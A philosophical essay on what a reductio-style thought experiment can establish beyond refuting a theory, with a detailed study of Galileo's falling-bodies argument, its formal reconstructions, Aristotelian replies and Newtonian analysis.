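# What a Thought Experiment That Refutes a Theory Can Also Prove

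## What a reductio proves and what counts as a positive result

A thought experiment is an imagined situation used to test or support a claim. Physicists, philosophers, mathematicians and economists use them, sometimes for situations that no laboratory could produce, such as a perfectly frictionless slope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual pattern, in which the experimenter imagines a scene, lets it run, sees what happens and draws a conclusion. Often the conclusion is that some theory is wrong, and the argument for it is a reductio ad absurdum (Latin for "reduction to absurdity"), or reductio. A reductio assumes a claim, derives a contradiction or some other unacceptable result from it, and rejects the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether such an argument can also show what is true instead.

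An argument can show that space has no edge without proving that space is infinite. The Roman poet Lucretius tried to prove both. He supposed that the universe has an edge and that someone throws a spear at it. If the spear flies on, there is space beyond the supposed edge. If the spear bounces back, something on the far side stopped it, and that thing takes up space too. Either way the universe has no edge, so Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. That conclusion needs another premise, that whatever has no edge is infinite, and this premise is false. A circle has no edge, but its length is finite, and mathematicians have since learned to describe three-dimensional spaces of the same sort.

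### Three inferences under one name

The simplest reductio goes from "P leads to a contradiction" to "not P". The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational has this form. Suppose the root equals a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and equals 2k for some whole number k. This gives b² = 2k², so b is even as well. But the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms cannot both be even, so no such fraction exists.

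Outside mathematics, the unacceptable result is often milder than a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* also counts arguments that end in a plain falsehood or only an implausibility. Erwin Schrödinger's cat is an example of the last kind. Schrödinger imagined a cat shut in a box with a device that kills it if a radioactive atom decays. He pointed out that quantum theory, on Niels Bohr's reading, describes the unopened box as a blend of living cat and dead cat. This conflicts with a firm belief about cats but does not make the theory contradict itself, so a physicist who is willing to give up that belief can keep the theory. *What Makes the Reductio ad Absurdum an Important Tool for Rationality* (1998) draws the general conclusion that, in such arguments, "not P" is only as certain as the falsity of the result that P led to.

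A stronger inference goes from "not P leads to a contradiction" to "P". Classical logic allows it. Intuitionists, who hold that a mathematical proof must construct what it asserts, reject it as a general rule. Suppose, for example, that an irrational number raised to an irrational power is never rational. Then √2 to the power √2 is irrational. Raising that number to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so the supposition is false. Classical mathematicians conclude that some pair of irrational numbers gives a rational result. Intuitionists reply that the argument refutes only the claim that no such pair exists, because it leaves two candidates and doesn't settle which one works.

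Few scientists share the intuitionists' objection to proving a law L by refuting "not L". The obstacle for most scientists is that "not L" covers every way L could fail. A physicist who refutes one rival theory rules out only one of those ways, so even in classical logic this establishes much less than refuting "not L" would.

Most thought experiments use neither form in its pure state, because the contradiction rarely comes out of the theory alone. It comes out of the theory together with other assumptions. Call the theory under attack the target, P, and everything else that the derivation uses the background premises, K. From "P and K lead to a contradiction" logic yields only this:

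not P, or not K.

If K contains five separate premises, the fault could lie with any of them or with the theory being tested. Formal proofs avoid this difficulty because their other premises are taken as given. The textbook chapter *Propositional Logic* explains that the rules of its system never lead from truths to a falsehood, so when a falsehood appears, the assumption that began the derivation is suspect. Physicists and moral philosophers have no similar guarantee that the premises in K are true.

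The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point central to his account of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* reports his argument that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses. Two cases from astronomy support him. In the nineteenth century, both Uranus and Mercury strayed from the paths that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. For Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the background premise that they knew of all the planets, which led them to find Neptune. They tried the same remedy for Mercury, but it failed, and physicists eventually resolved the conflict by replacing Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's. The two conflicts looked alike at the start, and astronomers could not have determined by logic alone which premise to drop.

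An example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, discussed in *On the Very Idea of a Thought Experiment* (Goffi and Roux 2011), shows how people choose which belief to give up. A person believes that a certain band is made of rubber, that it does not conduct electricity, and that copper things do conduct. Now suppose that the band were copper. The person must give up "it is made of rubber", and can then keep "this band does not conduct" or "copper things conduct", but not both. Almost everybody keeps the statement about copper, because a general law is harder to give up than a fact about one band. Goffi and Roux see thought experiments as consistency tests of this kind, in which the experimenter looks for the weakest link in a body of beliefs. That seems right, and it matters for positive claims. The contradiction shows only that some belief must go, so the experimenter has to use other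 knowledge to judge which one is weakest.

### Why the negation of a law is not another law

Even if the background premises are all secure and the target is false, how much we learn depends on the target's form. The negation of the law that all springs stretch in proportion to their load is that at least one spring, under at least one load, does not. This negation, "for some x, not F(x)", is far weaker than the claim that no spring ever stretches in proportion to its load, "for all x, not F(x)". The law and the stronger claim cannot both be true, but both are false if some springs stretch in proportion to their load and others don't.

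The negation also doesn't supply a new formula. If springs do not all stretch in proportion to load, the stretch might grow with the square of the load or with its square root, each material might have its own rule, or the old rule might hold only up to a certain load. All of these are compatible with the refutation. The philosopher Karl Popper described laws of nature as prohibitions, which rule out certain events. By contrast, the statement that some spring somewhere doesn't follow the old law rules out nothing except that law, so an engineer can't use it to predict how far the next spring will stretch.

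A reductio proves something more general when its target claims that something exists, because the negation of such a claim is universal. Refuting "there is an edge to space" proves that space has no edge anywhere, and refuting "some machine can run forever without fuel" proves that no machine can, which physicists treat as a law. To judge whether a reductio has a positive result, it therefore helps to consider what the target claimed before considering how ingenious the argument was.

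### Five things a reductio might establish

"Positive result" can mean at least five different things, and disputes about thought experiments sometimes depend on which one a writer has in mind.

- A universal negative. Half of any positive fraction is a smaller positive fraction, so no positive fraction is the smallest.
- The last remaining alternative. The Flemish engineer Simon Stevin asked which way a chain would slide if it lay over a frictionless double slope. Joined into a loop, a sliding chain would never stop, which is impossible, so it must stay where it is.
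- A condition that every successful theory must meet. Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs are justified but true only by luck. His cases do not reveal what knowledge is, but any adequate account of it has to deal with luck.
- A reason to give up a particular premise. Judith Thomson imagined a person whom strangers have connected, without consent, to an unconscious violinist who needs the connection for nine months to survive. If the person may disconnect, a right to life does not include a right to whatever sustains it, and an argument against abortion that runs the two together loses a premise.
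- A higher probability for a rival. An alibi for one suspect can make each of the others likelier to be guilty, without convicting any of them.

A refutation alone proves only the universal negative, and only when the target has the right form and the background premises hold. Stevin's result also needs an exhaustiveness premise, the assumption that the alternatives considered are the only ones. That premise holds in his case because a chain on a double slope can only slide one way, slide the other way or stay put. Lucretius wrongly assumed that "bounded or infinite" was a complete list.

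### How philosophers sort thought experiments

Three classifications recur in the debate, and they differ in how far they allow for positive results. In 1959, Popper sorted thought experiments by their use. A heuristic use illustrates a theory, as when a teacher explains atoms by imagining a piece of gold cut smaller and smaller until no further cut is possible. A critical use attacks a theory, and Popper's model for it was Galileo's argument against Aristotle on falling bodies. An apologetic use defends a theory, and Popper was deeply suspicious of it.

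Popper worried about the assumptions that a defender can slip in. Every thought experiment involves idealisations, and Popper proposed that those used in an argument must be concessions to the opponent, or at least acceptable to the opponent. Sadi Carnot's imaginary heat engine meets this rule because its idealisations all make the engine more efficient, which favours anyone who thinks an engine could do better than the theory allows. Popper thought that Bohr's defence of quantum theory broke the rule. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen described two particles that meet and then fly apart. A physicist who measures one of them can calculate the position or the momentum of the other without touching it. This counted against the view that uncertainty arises because a measurement disturbs the particle. As Popper read it, Bohr's reply moved the disturbance from the particle to the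 frame of reference in which physicists describe it. Popper complained that this was a new doctrine, and that Bohr should have admitted that the old one had failed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Popper's case against apologetic uses very limited, since he drew it entirely from quantum physics and said little about why critical uses succeed. His rule also looks too strict if it forbids a defender to rely on any independent theory that the critic has not yet accepted, however good the evidence for it. Still, he noticed an important difference between criticizing a theory and establishing a positive claim. A critic can borrow the opponent's premises without believing them, because the aim is to show that the opponent's own commitments conflict. An argument for a positive claim needs premises that are true, or at least well supported, and agreement between two disputants does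 not guarantee that. Goffi and Roux, who judge a thought experiment's success by its power to convince, concede that shared assumptions can yield false conclusions.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen, in *Precis of Thought Experiments*, sorts by logical form instead. He represents every thought experiment as a small paradox, a set of statements that are plausible one by one and inconsistent together. A "necessity refuter" shows that a theory forbids something that is in fact possible. Gettier's attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief is the favourite example. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, and infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins. In the event Smith gets it, and happens to have ten coins too. The paradox consists of five statements:

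1. Knowledge is justified true belief.
2. If so, then necessarily anyone with a justified true belief has knowledge.
3. If that is necessary and Smith's belief were justified but true only by luck, Smith would have knowledge by luck.
4. Nobody can have knowledge by luck.
5. A belief can be justified and true only by luck.

Most philosophers respond to Gettier's cases by giving up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Richard Feldman, in *Feldman on Sorensen's Thought Experiments*, attributes the cases' success to the fact that the alternatives are hard to believe. To keep the definition, a philosopher would have to deny that it has the stated implication, that a justified belief could be true by luck, or that the consequence is absurd.

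Sorensen's other form, the "possibility refuter", shows that a theory allows too much. Suppose a theory allows for an all-powerful God, and we ask whether that God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Whether the answer is yes or no, there is a task that God cannot perform, so the theory should not allow that possibility.

Even these sets omit a premise needed for a contradiction. On David Lewis's standard account of "would" statements, statement 3 counts as true by default if no situation sufficiently like the actual one makes its if-clause true. All five statements could then hold at once. The contradiction requires the further premise that if something possible would bring about another thing, that other thing is also possible. Hardly anyone would dispute this in Gettier's case, but the scheme was meant to list such background premises.

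In *Sorensen's Reply to Bunzl and Feldman*, Sorensen described his scheme as pragmatic in spirit and allowed that other formulations are possible. *Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates* likewise treats refutation as one role among several. Sorensen's scheme offers only a modest account of positive results. Its official aim is always to refute the theory that the paradox starts from, though Sorensen adds that an experimenter can "pursue a richer agenda through indirect means".

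James Robert Brown, a Canadian philosopher of science, divides thought experiments mainly into destructive and constructive ones. A destructive thought experiment may draw a contradiction out of a theory, show that the theory conflicts with other beliefs, as Schrödinger's did, or undermine one of its premises. It may also answer an earlier thought experiment. Newton, for example, had argued for absolute space from a spinning bucket in which the water climbs the sides. Ernst Mach replied that the water would climb just as well if the bucket stood still and a very thick, massive ring turned around it. This alternative only had to be plausible to weaken Newton's case. Constructive thought experiments give positive results, because they support or illuminate a theory. Newton's imaginary cannon, which fires a ball so fast that it circles the earth, makes clear how gravity holds the moon in orbit.

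The boundary between refuting one claim and establishing another is loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Thomson's violinist on both sides, once for undermining an argument against abortion and once for showing that abortion can be permissible even if the fetus has a right to life. Brown's boldest claim is about a small group that he deliberately places on both sides and calls Platonic thought experiments. Stuart (2012), in *James R. Brown, The Laboratory of the Mind*, describes them as destroying one theory and establishing another at the same time, and Brown credits them with giving the mind a direct view of laws of nature. His chief example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies, which Popper had admired as pure criticism.

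## Galileo's argument against Aristotle on falling bodies

Galileo published the argument in 1638 in *Two New Sciences*, a dialogue among three friends. Salviati speaks for Galileo, Simplicio defends Aristotle, and Sagredo is a well-informed layman. They are discussing whether anything could move in a vacuum. Aristotle thought not, partly because of a law that Simplicio states. Under this law, bodies fall through the same medium at speeds proportional to their weights, so a body ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast.

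Salviati doubts that Aristotle ever tested his law of falling bodies. Suppose two stones, one ten times as heavy as the other, are dropped together from a height of 100 cubits (about 50 metres). If the law is right, the light stone will have fallen only ten cubits when the heavy one lands. Sagredo has made a similar test from 200 cubits, with a cannon ball of a hundred pounds or more and a musket ball of half a pound, and the cannon ball landed less than a hand's span ahead. Salviati then offers to prove Aristotle wrong without further experiment.

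Simplicio agrees that each falling body has a definite speed fixed by nature, which only some force or resistance can change. (Falling bodies speed up, but a reader can take "speed" to mean the average speed over a given drop.) He also agrees that if a fast body is tied to a slow one, the slow one will hold the fast one back and the fast one will speed the slow one up. Suppose a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four. Tied together, they must fall with a speed below eight. But together they are heavier than the large stone alone, so a heavier body falls more slowly than a lighter one, which contradicts Aristotle's claim that heavier bodies fall faster.

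The conflict is even plainer if speed is exactly proportional to weight. The large stone then weighs twice as much as the small one, and the pair weighs three times as much as the small one, so the pair should fall with a speed of twelve, which contradicts its falling with a speed below eight.

Salviati limits the argument to bodies of the same material, a condition that many retellings drop. Palmieri (2005), in *Spuntar lo scoglio più duro*, calls the version that circulates among philosophers a cartoon. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, explains that the condition let Galileo examine the effect of weight separately from the effect of density, because stones of one material and one shape differ only in size.

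### The derivation line by line

Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, puts the argument into symbols. Let S(w) be the speed at which a body of weight w falls. The argument has four premises:

1. Heavier bodies fall faster: if w > w*, then S(w) > S(w*).
2. Speeds average: if S(w) > S(w*), then S(w) > S(w + w*) > S(w*).
3. Weights add: w + w* > w.
4. There are two unequal bodies: w₁ > w₂.

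The contradiction follows in four more steps:

5. S(w₁) > S(w₂), from 1 and 4.
6. S(w₁) > S(w₁ + w₂) > S(w₂), from 2 and 5.
7. w₁ + w₂ > w₁, from 3.
8. S(w₁ + w₂) > S(w₁), from 1 and 7.

In line 6 the pair falls more slowly than the large stone, and in line 8 it falls faster.

The derivation assumes only that heavier bodies fall faster, which is weaker than Aristotle's claim that they fall faster in proportion to their weight. It therefore counts equally against a law on which speed grows with the square root of weight, or any other rule that always gives the heavier body more speed. It also uses only half of the averaging premise, the claim that the pair falls more slowly than the large stone. Line 8 conflicts with that claim whether or not the pair falls faster than the small stone.

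Writing speed as S(w) assumes that weight alone determines it. Two stones on a string and one round stone of the same total weight then have the same speed, S(w₁ + w₂). Aristotle's law, as Simplicio states it, implies this, but someone with a looser law, on which speed also depends on shape, would not accept it.

Gruszczyński (2020), in *Parts of Falling Objects*, makes the argument even more explicit. Because the argument compares a whole with its parts, Gruszczyński uses the formal theory of parts and wholes, in which the "sum" of two objects is the object they make up together. The argument also needs a further principle, which Galileo relied on without stating. To resolve the contradiction, Gruszczyński rejects Aristotle's law rather than a background premise, because the law is the most doubtful assumption.

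Whether that suspicion is fair depends on the other premises. Nobody denies that there are two unequal bodies, so the premises left to examine are that speeds average and that weights add. Schrenk uses a joke to show that premises of this kind need support. Little Aristotle says that a big portion of ice cream is better than a small one. His cousin Galileo tells him to tip both into one bowl. The combined portion should be better than the big one because it is bigger, but also worse because the small portion lowers the average quality. The cousin concludes that all portions are equally good, and reaches for the big one. The joke works because we have no reason to think that the goodness of portions averages. The argument about stones is better only if there is some reason to think that the speeds of falling bodies do.

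### One body or two

In the usual theory of parts and wholes, any two objects have a sum, whether or not anything connects them. Two stones dropped a metre apart would then count as a third, heavier object, which by Aristotle's law would have to fall faster than either stone. Since no Aristotelian meant anything so absurd, the law must be about bodies in some narrower sense, and Schrenk's defence of Aristotle uses this point.

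The contradiction disappears whether the tied stones count as one body or two. If tying them together makes them one body, that body has its own natural speed, which is higher than the large stone's because it weighs more. It no longer contains a slow stone that could hold back a fast one, so the averaging premise is false. If the stones remain two bodies, the slow one does hold back the fast one, but no single body has their combined weight, so the premise that weights add fails.

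The defence requires a definite point at which two bodies become one. Schrenk quotes a version of the thought experiment by the philosopher Simon Blackburn that makes such a point hard to believe in. In it, the rod connecting the two ends of a falling dumbbell gets thinner and thinner until it breaks. There is one heavy body until the break and two lighter ones afterwards. If speed is proportional to weight and the two ends weigh the same, the break must halve their speed, which Blackburn finds incredible.

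Schrenk also finds it incredible that falling things would suddenly slow down when a thread breaks, but points out that the idea is not self-contradictory. We know it is false because we have seen things fall, and Salviati had promised to do without further experiment. That is a fair complaint about the promise, but it does little to support Aristotle's theory, since a theory needs more in its favour than being consistent.

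An Aristotelian could also answer Blackburn that the dumbbell slows gradually as the rod thins, with no jump at the end. But then two dumbbells of the same weight would fall at different speeds if their rods differed in thickness, so weight would no longer determine how fast a body falls.

In the dialogue, Simplicio objects that the small stone adds weight to the large one, and he does not see why the extra weight would not increase the speed, or at least why it would reduce it. Salviati answers that the small stone adds no weight during the fall. A handful of hemp on top of a stone makes it heavier in a balance, but when both fall, the hemp no longer presses on the stone. Similarly, a load presses on our shoulders only while we hold it up, and if we fell as fast as the load, we would not feel it. Salviati compares this to trying to strike a man with a lance while he runs away as fast as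 his pursuer.

This answer seems to undermine Salviati's own argument, which depends on the pair being heavier than the large stone. Schrenk thinks it helps Aristotle, because it suggests a rule for when two bodies become one. Under this rule, stones joined at rest add their weights and fall faster, as a single body, while stones joined in mid-air remain two bodies, and their speeds average. The rule is consistent, but Schrenk admits that it is artificial and that an experiment would count against it, since stones fall almost exactly alike no matter when they are joined.

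Salviati seems to use "weight" both for what a balance measures when the stones are at rest and for how hard one falling stone presses on another. Aristotle's law is about weight in a balance, and in that sense the pair is heavier than the large stone. So the hemp example doesn't refute the premise that weights add. It helps to explain, on either theory, why the extra weight brings no extra speed. If light things fall more slowly, the hemp drags on the stone, and if everything falls equally fast, the hemp falls with the stone without pressing on it.

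Levinas (2023), in *A critique of one of Galileo's mental experiments*, denies that the argument refutes Aristotle. Aristotle's law was about natural motion, in which a heavy body seeks its place at the centre of the earth. Levinas argues that when two tied stones pull on each other, their motion is forced, so the law does not apply to them. He imagines a light wooden ball at the centre of a heavy, hollow iron sphere, with both released together. If Aristotle is right, the iron falls faster than the ball until its inner wall meets the ball. From then on each interferes with the other, and they fall at an intermediate speed. If the ball had been part of the sphere from the start, the two would be one body in natural motion and would fall faster than the iron alone.

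This defence would stop Aristotle's law from applying to any stone. An ordinary stone has a larger part and a smaller part. If those parts would fall at different speeds when separate, they should pull on each other inside the stone, so the stone's own fall would be forced. Levinas could reply that the parts of a true unity have no speeds of their own, but that is Schrenk's defence again and needs the same rule about unity. The iron sphere shows how odd that rule would be. Even if the same wood touches the same iron at the same place, the whole must fall faster with a dab of glue between them than without it.

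Levinas also offers an analogy with electric charge. Bodies A and B have the same mass m and positive charges q_A and q_B, with q_A the larger, and they fall towards a planet with a strong negative charge. Body A accelerates more than B. If someone ties the two together, the pair has more charge than A, but its acceleration is

a = (q_A + q_B)E / 2m + g,

where E is the strength of the electric field and g the acceleration due to gravity. This is exactly halfway between the accelerations of A and B. By Galileo's reasoning, Levinas says, we would have to conclude that charge makes no difference to how bodies fall, and that is false.

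The example does not help Aristotle. The true law about charge compares bodies of equal mass, and the tied pair has twice the mass of A, so the law does not imply that the pair accelerates more. Simplicio's law has no such condition. If someone claimed that more charge always means more acceleration, whatever the mass, the tied bodies would refute that claim just as the tied stones refute Simplicio's law. A law with a suitable extra condition can therefore avoid Galileo's refutation.

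### Whether imagining the stones adds anything

Tamar Szabó Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, accepts the refutation but thinks that it depends on imagining particular stones. She was arguing against John Norton, who holds that a thought experiment justifies only what the argument it contains justifies. Without the stones, Galileo's argument comes down to two general statements, that speeds average and that weights add, and a conclusion, that speed is not proportional to weight. Picha (2011), in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, sets out four ways in which, according to Gendler, an Aristotelian could escape from the general version:

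- Joined bodies have no definite natural speed.
- Joined bodies have no definite weight.
- Speeds and weights both average in bodies that are merely tied together, and both add in bodies that have become one.
- The speed and weight of joined bodies depend on how firmly they are joined.

A general argument needs two more principles to close these escapes. One is that every body has a physically determined speed and weight, including a body made by joining others. The other is that physics does not determine how many bodies there are, so "one body" and "two bodies" are only different descriptions of the same stones. An Aristotelian might well reject these large metaphysical claims. Gendler thinks that the imagined case makes them unnecessary. Someone who pictures two stones and a piece of string can see that tying the stones together does not remove their weight, and that their speed does not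 depend on how we count them. She writes that part of the thought experiment's function is "to bring the Aristotelian to accept certain ...". She concludes that a plain argument from the same information could not justify the same result.

Picha replies that hardly anyone believes the premises because of those metaphysical principles. Most of us first believed Pythagoras's theorem because a teacher told us, and only later learned a proof that supports it. In the same way, we learned as children that two things weigh more than one, and that holding hands with a slower runner slows us down. Such experiences support general statements about heavier and lighter bodies, so Picha writes the argument in general terms, without the speeds of eight and four, and claims that it loses nothing. The numbers help a reader understand the premises but are not evidence for them.

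Picha seems to be right about this. Imagining the stones may be the easiest way to call up what we know about ropes and weights, but that knowledge is what supports the premises, and a general argument can draw on it too. The refutation can then be no more certain than the experience behind it, which will disappoint anyone who hoped for a proof by thought alone. That experience is also a little indirect, since runners are not falling stones. El Skaf reports that in a version from about 1590, Galileo used a piece of wood and a bladder falling through air, but these differ in material as well as weight. Nobody had watched two stones of the same material with natural speeds of eight and four, because, if Galileo was right, there are no such stones. Bigaj (2022) finds the averaging premise compelling and assumes it without deciding whether it is a conceptual truth or a basic fact about the world.

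### Heavier bodies that do fall faster

Newtonian mechanics can settle the question that Bigaj leaves open. If forces F₁ and F₂ act on masses m₁ and m₂, the separate accelerations are F₁/m₁ and F₂/m₂. Tied together, the two bodies accelerate at

(F₁ + F₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

which lies between the separate values whenever those differ. This is the averaging premise, and it holds as long as joining the bodies does not change the outside forces on them. Near the earth, tying two stones together makes no real difference to the pull of gravity on each. Air resistance is less reliable, because it depends on the shape and surface that a body presents to the air.

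David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg have studied what follows from this. As Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2007), in *On poor and not so poor thought experiments*, recall, they had earlier described a range of real situations, some of which fit Aristotle's theory and others Galileo's. The situations that favour Aristotle involve terminal speed. A body that falls through air or a liquid meets a resistance that grows as it speeds up. In the simple case that Levinas works through, the resistance is a constant k times the speed v:

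m dv/dt = mg − kv.

The body gains speed until the resistance equals its weight, then falls at the constant speed v = mg/k. Two balls of the same size and shape have the same k. If one weighs ten times as much as the other, its terminal speed is ten times as high, as Aristotle's law requires.

Those two balls must differ in density, so Salviati's restriction to one material excludes them. But the same physics applies to balls of one material. When small lead balls sink slowly through a thick liquid, k is proportional to the radius and weight is proportional to the cube of the radius. Terminal speed is therefore proportional to the square of the radius, so the larger ball sinks faster, though not in proportion to its weight.

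In a passage that El Skaf quotes, Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that how fast two lead balls of different sizes fall when joined depends on how they are joined. If the balls hang side by side on a string, the pair's terminal speed lies between their separate terminal speeds. If someone melts them and casts a single ball, that ball falls faster than either original, because it has less surface than the two had together.

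We can work this out for two lead balls whose terminal speeds in a thick liquid are eight and four (Galileo's numbers, in arbitrary units), if we ignore how each ball disturbs the liquid around the other.

| | Weight | k | Terminal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ball | 22.63 | 2.83 | 8 |
| Small ball | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Both balls, tied | 30.63 | 4.83 | 6.3 |
| Both balls, melted into one | 30.63 | 3.13 | 9.8 |

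The averaging premise holds when the bodies are tied together but fails when they are melted into one, so it is not a conceptual truth about combining bodies. A defender of Galileo should therefore specify that the bodies are tied. The table also shows that whether "heavier bodies fall faster" is true depends on which bodies we mean. It is true of single lead balls in this liquid, so no thought experiment could refute it for them. If we include lead bodies of every shape, it is false, because the tied pair is heavier than the large ball but sinks more slowly.

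This helps with a difficulty that El Skaf raises. Aristotelians thought a vacuum impossible, so Galileo could not ask Simplicio to imagine one, and the stones in the dialogue fall through air. In air, a large ball lands slightly before a small one of the same material. Salviati admits that the gap is two finger-breadths and tells Simplicio not to hide Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits behind two fingers. Later in the dialogue, Galileo explains that air slows the small body more because it has more surface for its weight. El Skaf thinks that the refutation works only if we may ignore this effect, and that the later explanation entitles Galileo to do so. But Galileo does not need to ignore it. As long as the string leaves the air resistance on each stone unchanged, the tied stones fall more slowly than the large stone alone, and one such case is enough to refute the rule that heavier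 bodies fall faster.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg do not reject the refutation either. In *Experiments and Thought Experiments in Natural Science* (2001), Atkinson says that Galileo was mistaken to think he had demolished Aristotle's claim by pure thought. In their joint 2007 paper, they call the argument "unparalleled" in its destructive role and find a serious flaw only in the further claim that all bodies fall equally fast. The two verdicts are compatible if we stress the word "pure", since the argument does refute Aristotle's law but relies on a premise we know from experience.

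### The claim that the argument refutes

Galileo refuted the claim that, of any two bodies of the same material in the same medium, whatever their shape, the heavier falls faster. Whether Aristotle himself held exactly this is a separate historical question, and Schrenk, for one, relies on Galileo's report of him. The refutation has three premises besides the target:

- There are two bodies of unequal weight.
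- When someone ties them together, they form a body to which the law applies, and it weighs more in a balance than the heavier one alone.
- The tied pair falls no faster than the heavier one would fall alone.

The premise about speed is weaker than the averaging premise, and it has to be true of only one pair of bodies. We have good evidence for it, but that evidence comes from experience. Schrenk and Levinas reject the premise that the pair counts as a body, and they can do so without contradicting themselves. But they then need a rule for when two stones become one, and the available rules make a stone's speed depend on whether it is glued to another, or on when someone tied the two together.

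A real experiment could have refuted the proportional form of the law more directly. Peijnenburg and Atkinson point out that if a lead ball takes five seconds to fall from a tower, a ball with a tenth of its weight should take fifty. They report that Simon Stevin published such a test in 1605. He dropped two balls, one ten times as heavy as the other, thirty feet onto a plank, and the two impacts sounded like one. Such a test can't rule out a very small advantage for the heavier ball, whereas Galileo's argument applies however small the advantage is. Salviati goes beyond refutation and immediately infers that large and small bodies of the same density fall at the same speed.

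## From the refutation to equal speeds of fall

The condition about density limits this conclusion to bodies of equal density, such as two pieces of lead or two pieces of oak. Translations of Galileo call density "specific gravity" or "specific weight", meaning a body's weight for its size. Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration* reprints the pages that follow. There, Sagredo repeats the condition and adds that Salviati can hardly expect anyone to believe that a cork ball falls as fast as a lead one.

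Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, draws the conclusion without the condition. Once the contradiction has refuted Aristotle's theory, Brown finds it "perfectly obvious" that "they all move at the same speed". He writes this as H = L = H + L, where these are the speeds of the heavy body, the light body and the two joined together. Brown knows that a cannon ball dropped through air lands before a musket ball, and that Galileo never dropped anything in a vacuum. He is impressed that we get from the old theory to the new one without any new observation.

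Equal speeds remove the contradiction. If every stone falls at a speed of eight, no stone holds another back, and the pair also falls at eight, whatever it weighs. But that is a reason to believe in equal speeds only if nothing else removes the contradiction, or if there is separate evidence for them.

### Other ways out of the contradiction

Schrenk says there are innumerable alternatives to equal speeds of fall. Lighter bodies might fall faster than heavier ones, in inverse proportion to their weights. Different bodies might also behave differently, as different springs might. Gruszczyński remarks that the usual argument that weight has no influence rests on the tacit assumption that lighter bodies do not fall faster. Bigaj accepts the refutation but also treats the new law as a separate question.

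As a repair, Schrenk suggests running the argument again with "faster" and "slower" exchanged. Suppose lighter bodies always fall faster, so that a large stone falls at a speed of four and a small one at a speed of eight. If they are tied together, the small stone speeds up the large one, and the pair falls at a speed above four. But the pair is heavier than the large stone, so by this rule it falls at a speed below four. The rule therefore fails in the same way as Aristotle's.

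With S(w) again standing for the speed of a body of weight w, the two refutations give two statements:

- For some w > w*, S(w) ≤ S(w*).
- For some w > w*, S(w) ≥ S(w*).

In at least one pair of bodies, the heavier falls no faster than the lighter, and in at least one pair, the heavier falls no slower. These may be different pairs, so it doesn't follow that any two bodies fall equally fast. Schrenk reaches that conclusion by assuming that nature is uniform, meaning that speed depends on weight in the same way for all bodies. Heavier bodies then always fall faster than lighter ones, always fall slower, or always fall equally fast, and the first two options have been ruled out.

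This argument needs a strong sense of "uniform." Plants grow faster with more water up to a point and more slowly beyond it, and botanists don't take this to make nature irregular. Speed might likewise rise with weight up to ten pounds and fall after that. A single rule would then govern all bodies, and neither refutation would rule it out. To exclude it, Schrenk has to assume that the comparison between a heavier and a lighter body comes out the same way for every pair: the heavier one always falls faster, always falls more slowly, or always falls at the same speed. This exhaustiveness premise is much less obvious than the uniformity that scientists usually take for granted.

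In a footnote, Schrenk suspects that there is a shorter way, which is to apply Galileo's argument to the weaker claim that at least one heavier body falls faster than some lighter one. A contradiction here would prove that no heavier body ever falls faster than a lighter one. But two stones don't produce a contradiction. If the heavier stone falls with a speed of eight, the lighter with a speed of four and the pair with a speed of six, the pair is heavier than the large stone but slower, which the weaker claim allows. Galileo's contradiction came from the general rule that heavier bodies always fall faster, which the weaker claim leaves out.

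### Adding the premise that only weight matters

Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, rewrites the thought experiment as a numbered argument. The refutation succeeds, but El Skaf reports that to reach equal speeds Norton has to add assumption 8a, that the speed of a falling body depends only on its weight. Peijnenburg and Atkinson trace the flaw in Galileo's positive claim to the same hidden assumption.

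With 8a, we can derive equal speeds in a few steps. The derivation uses a slightly fuller form of the averaging premise than Galileo's. Joined bodies fall at a speed between their separate speeds, or at the same speed if those are equal. In the dialogue, Simplicio agrees to the premise only for bodies whose speeds differ. Galileo had argued for the equal case a few years earlier in the *Postils to Rocco* (about 1634), a set of comments on a book by the Aristotelian Antonio Rocco, which Palmieri brought into the debate. If two equal bricks falling at the same speed join on the way down, neither can speed up the other, because neither is moving faster, so they keep falling at that speed.

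1. Tie together two stones of weight w. Each falls at S(w), so the pair does too. The pair weighs 2w, and by 8a every body of that weight falls at the same speed, so S(2w) = S(w).
2. Tie on a third stone of weight w, then a fourth, and so on. For every whole number n, S(nw) = S(w).
3. Now think of a stone of weight w as n small stones of weight w/n. By step 2, S(w/n) = S(w).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give S(mw/n) = S(w) for all whole numbers m and n. A stone of one pound falls as fast as a stone of two pounds, or of seven fifths of a pound.
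5. Some weights, such as 1 and √2, are not in the ratio of two whole numbers. But √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, which are fractions. If speed never decreases as weight grows, or never increases, then S(√2) lies between S(1.41) and S(1.42), and both of those equal S(1).

Speed is therefore the same for all weights. In step 5 we could instead assume continuity, meaning that speed does not jump when weight changes very slightly. We need some assumption of this kind, because mathematicians can construct rules on which speeds average and yet stones of weight 1 and √2 fall at different speeds. Under such a rule, every range of weights, however narrow, would contain stones of both speeds, so filing dust off a stone could make its speed jump back and forth.

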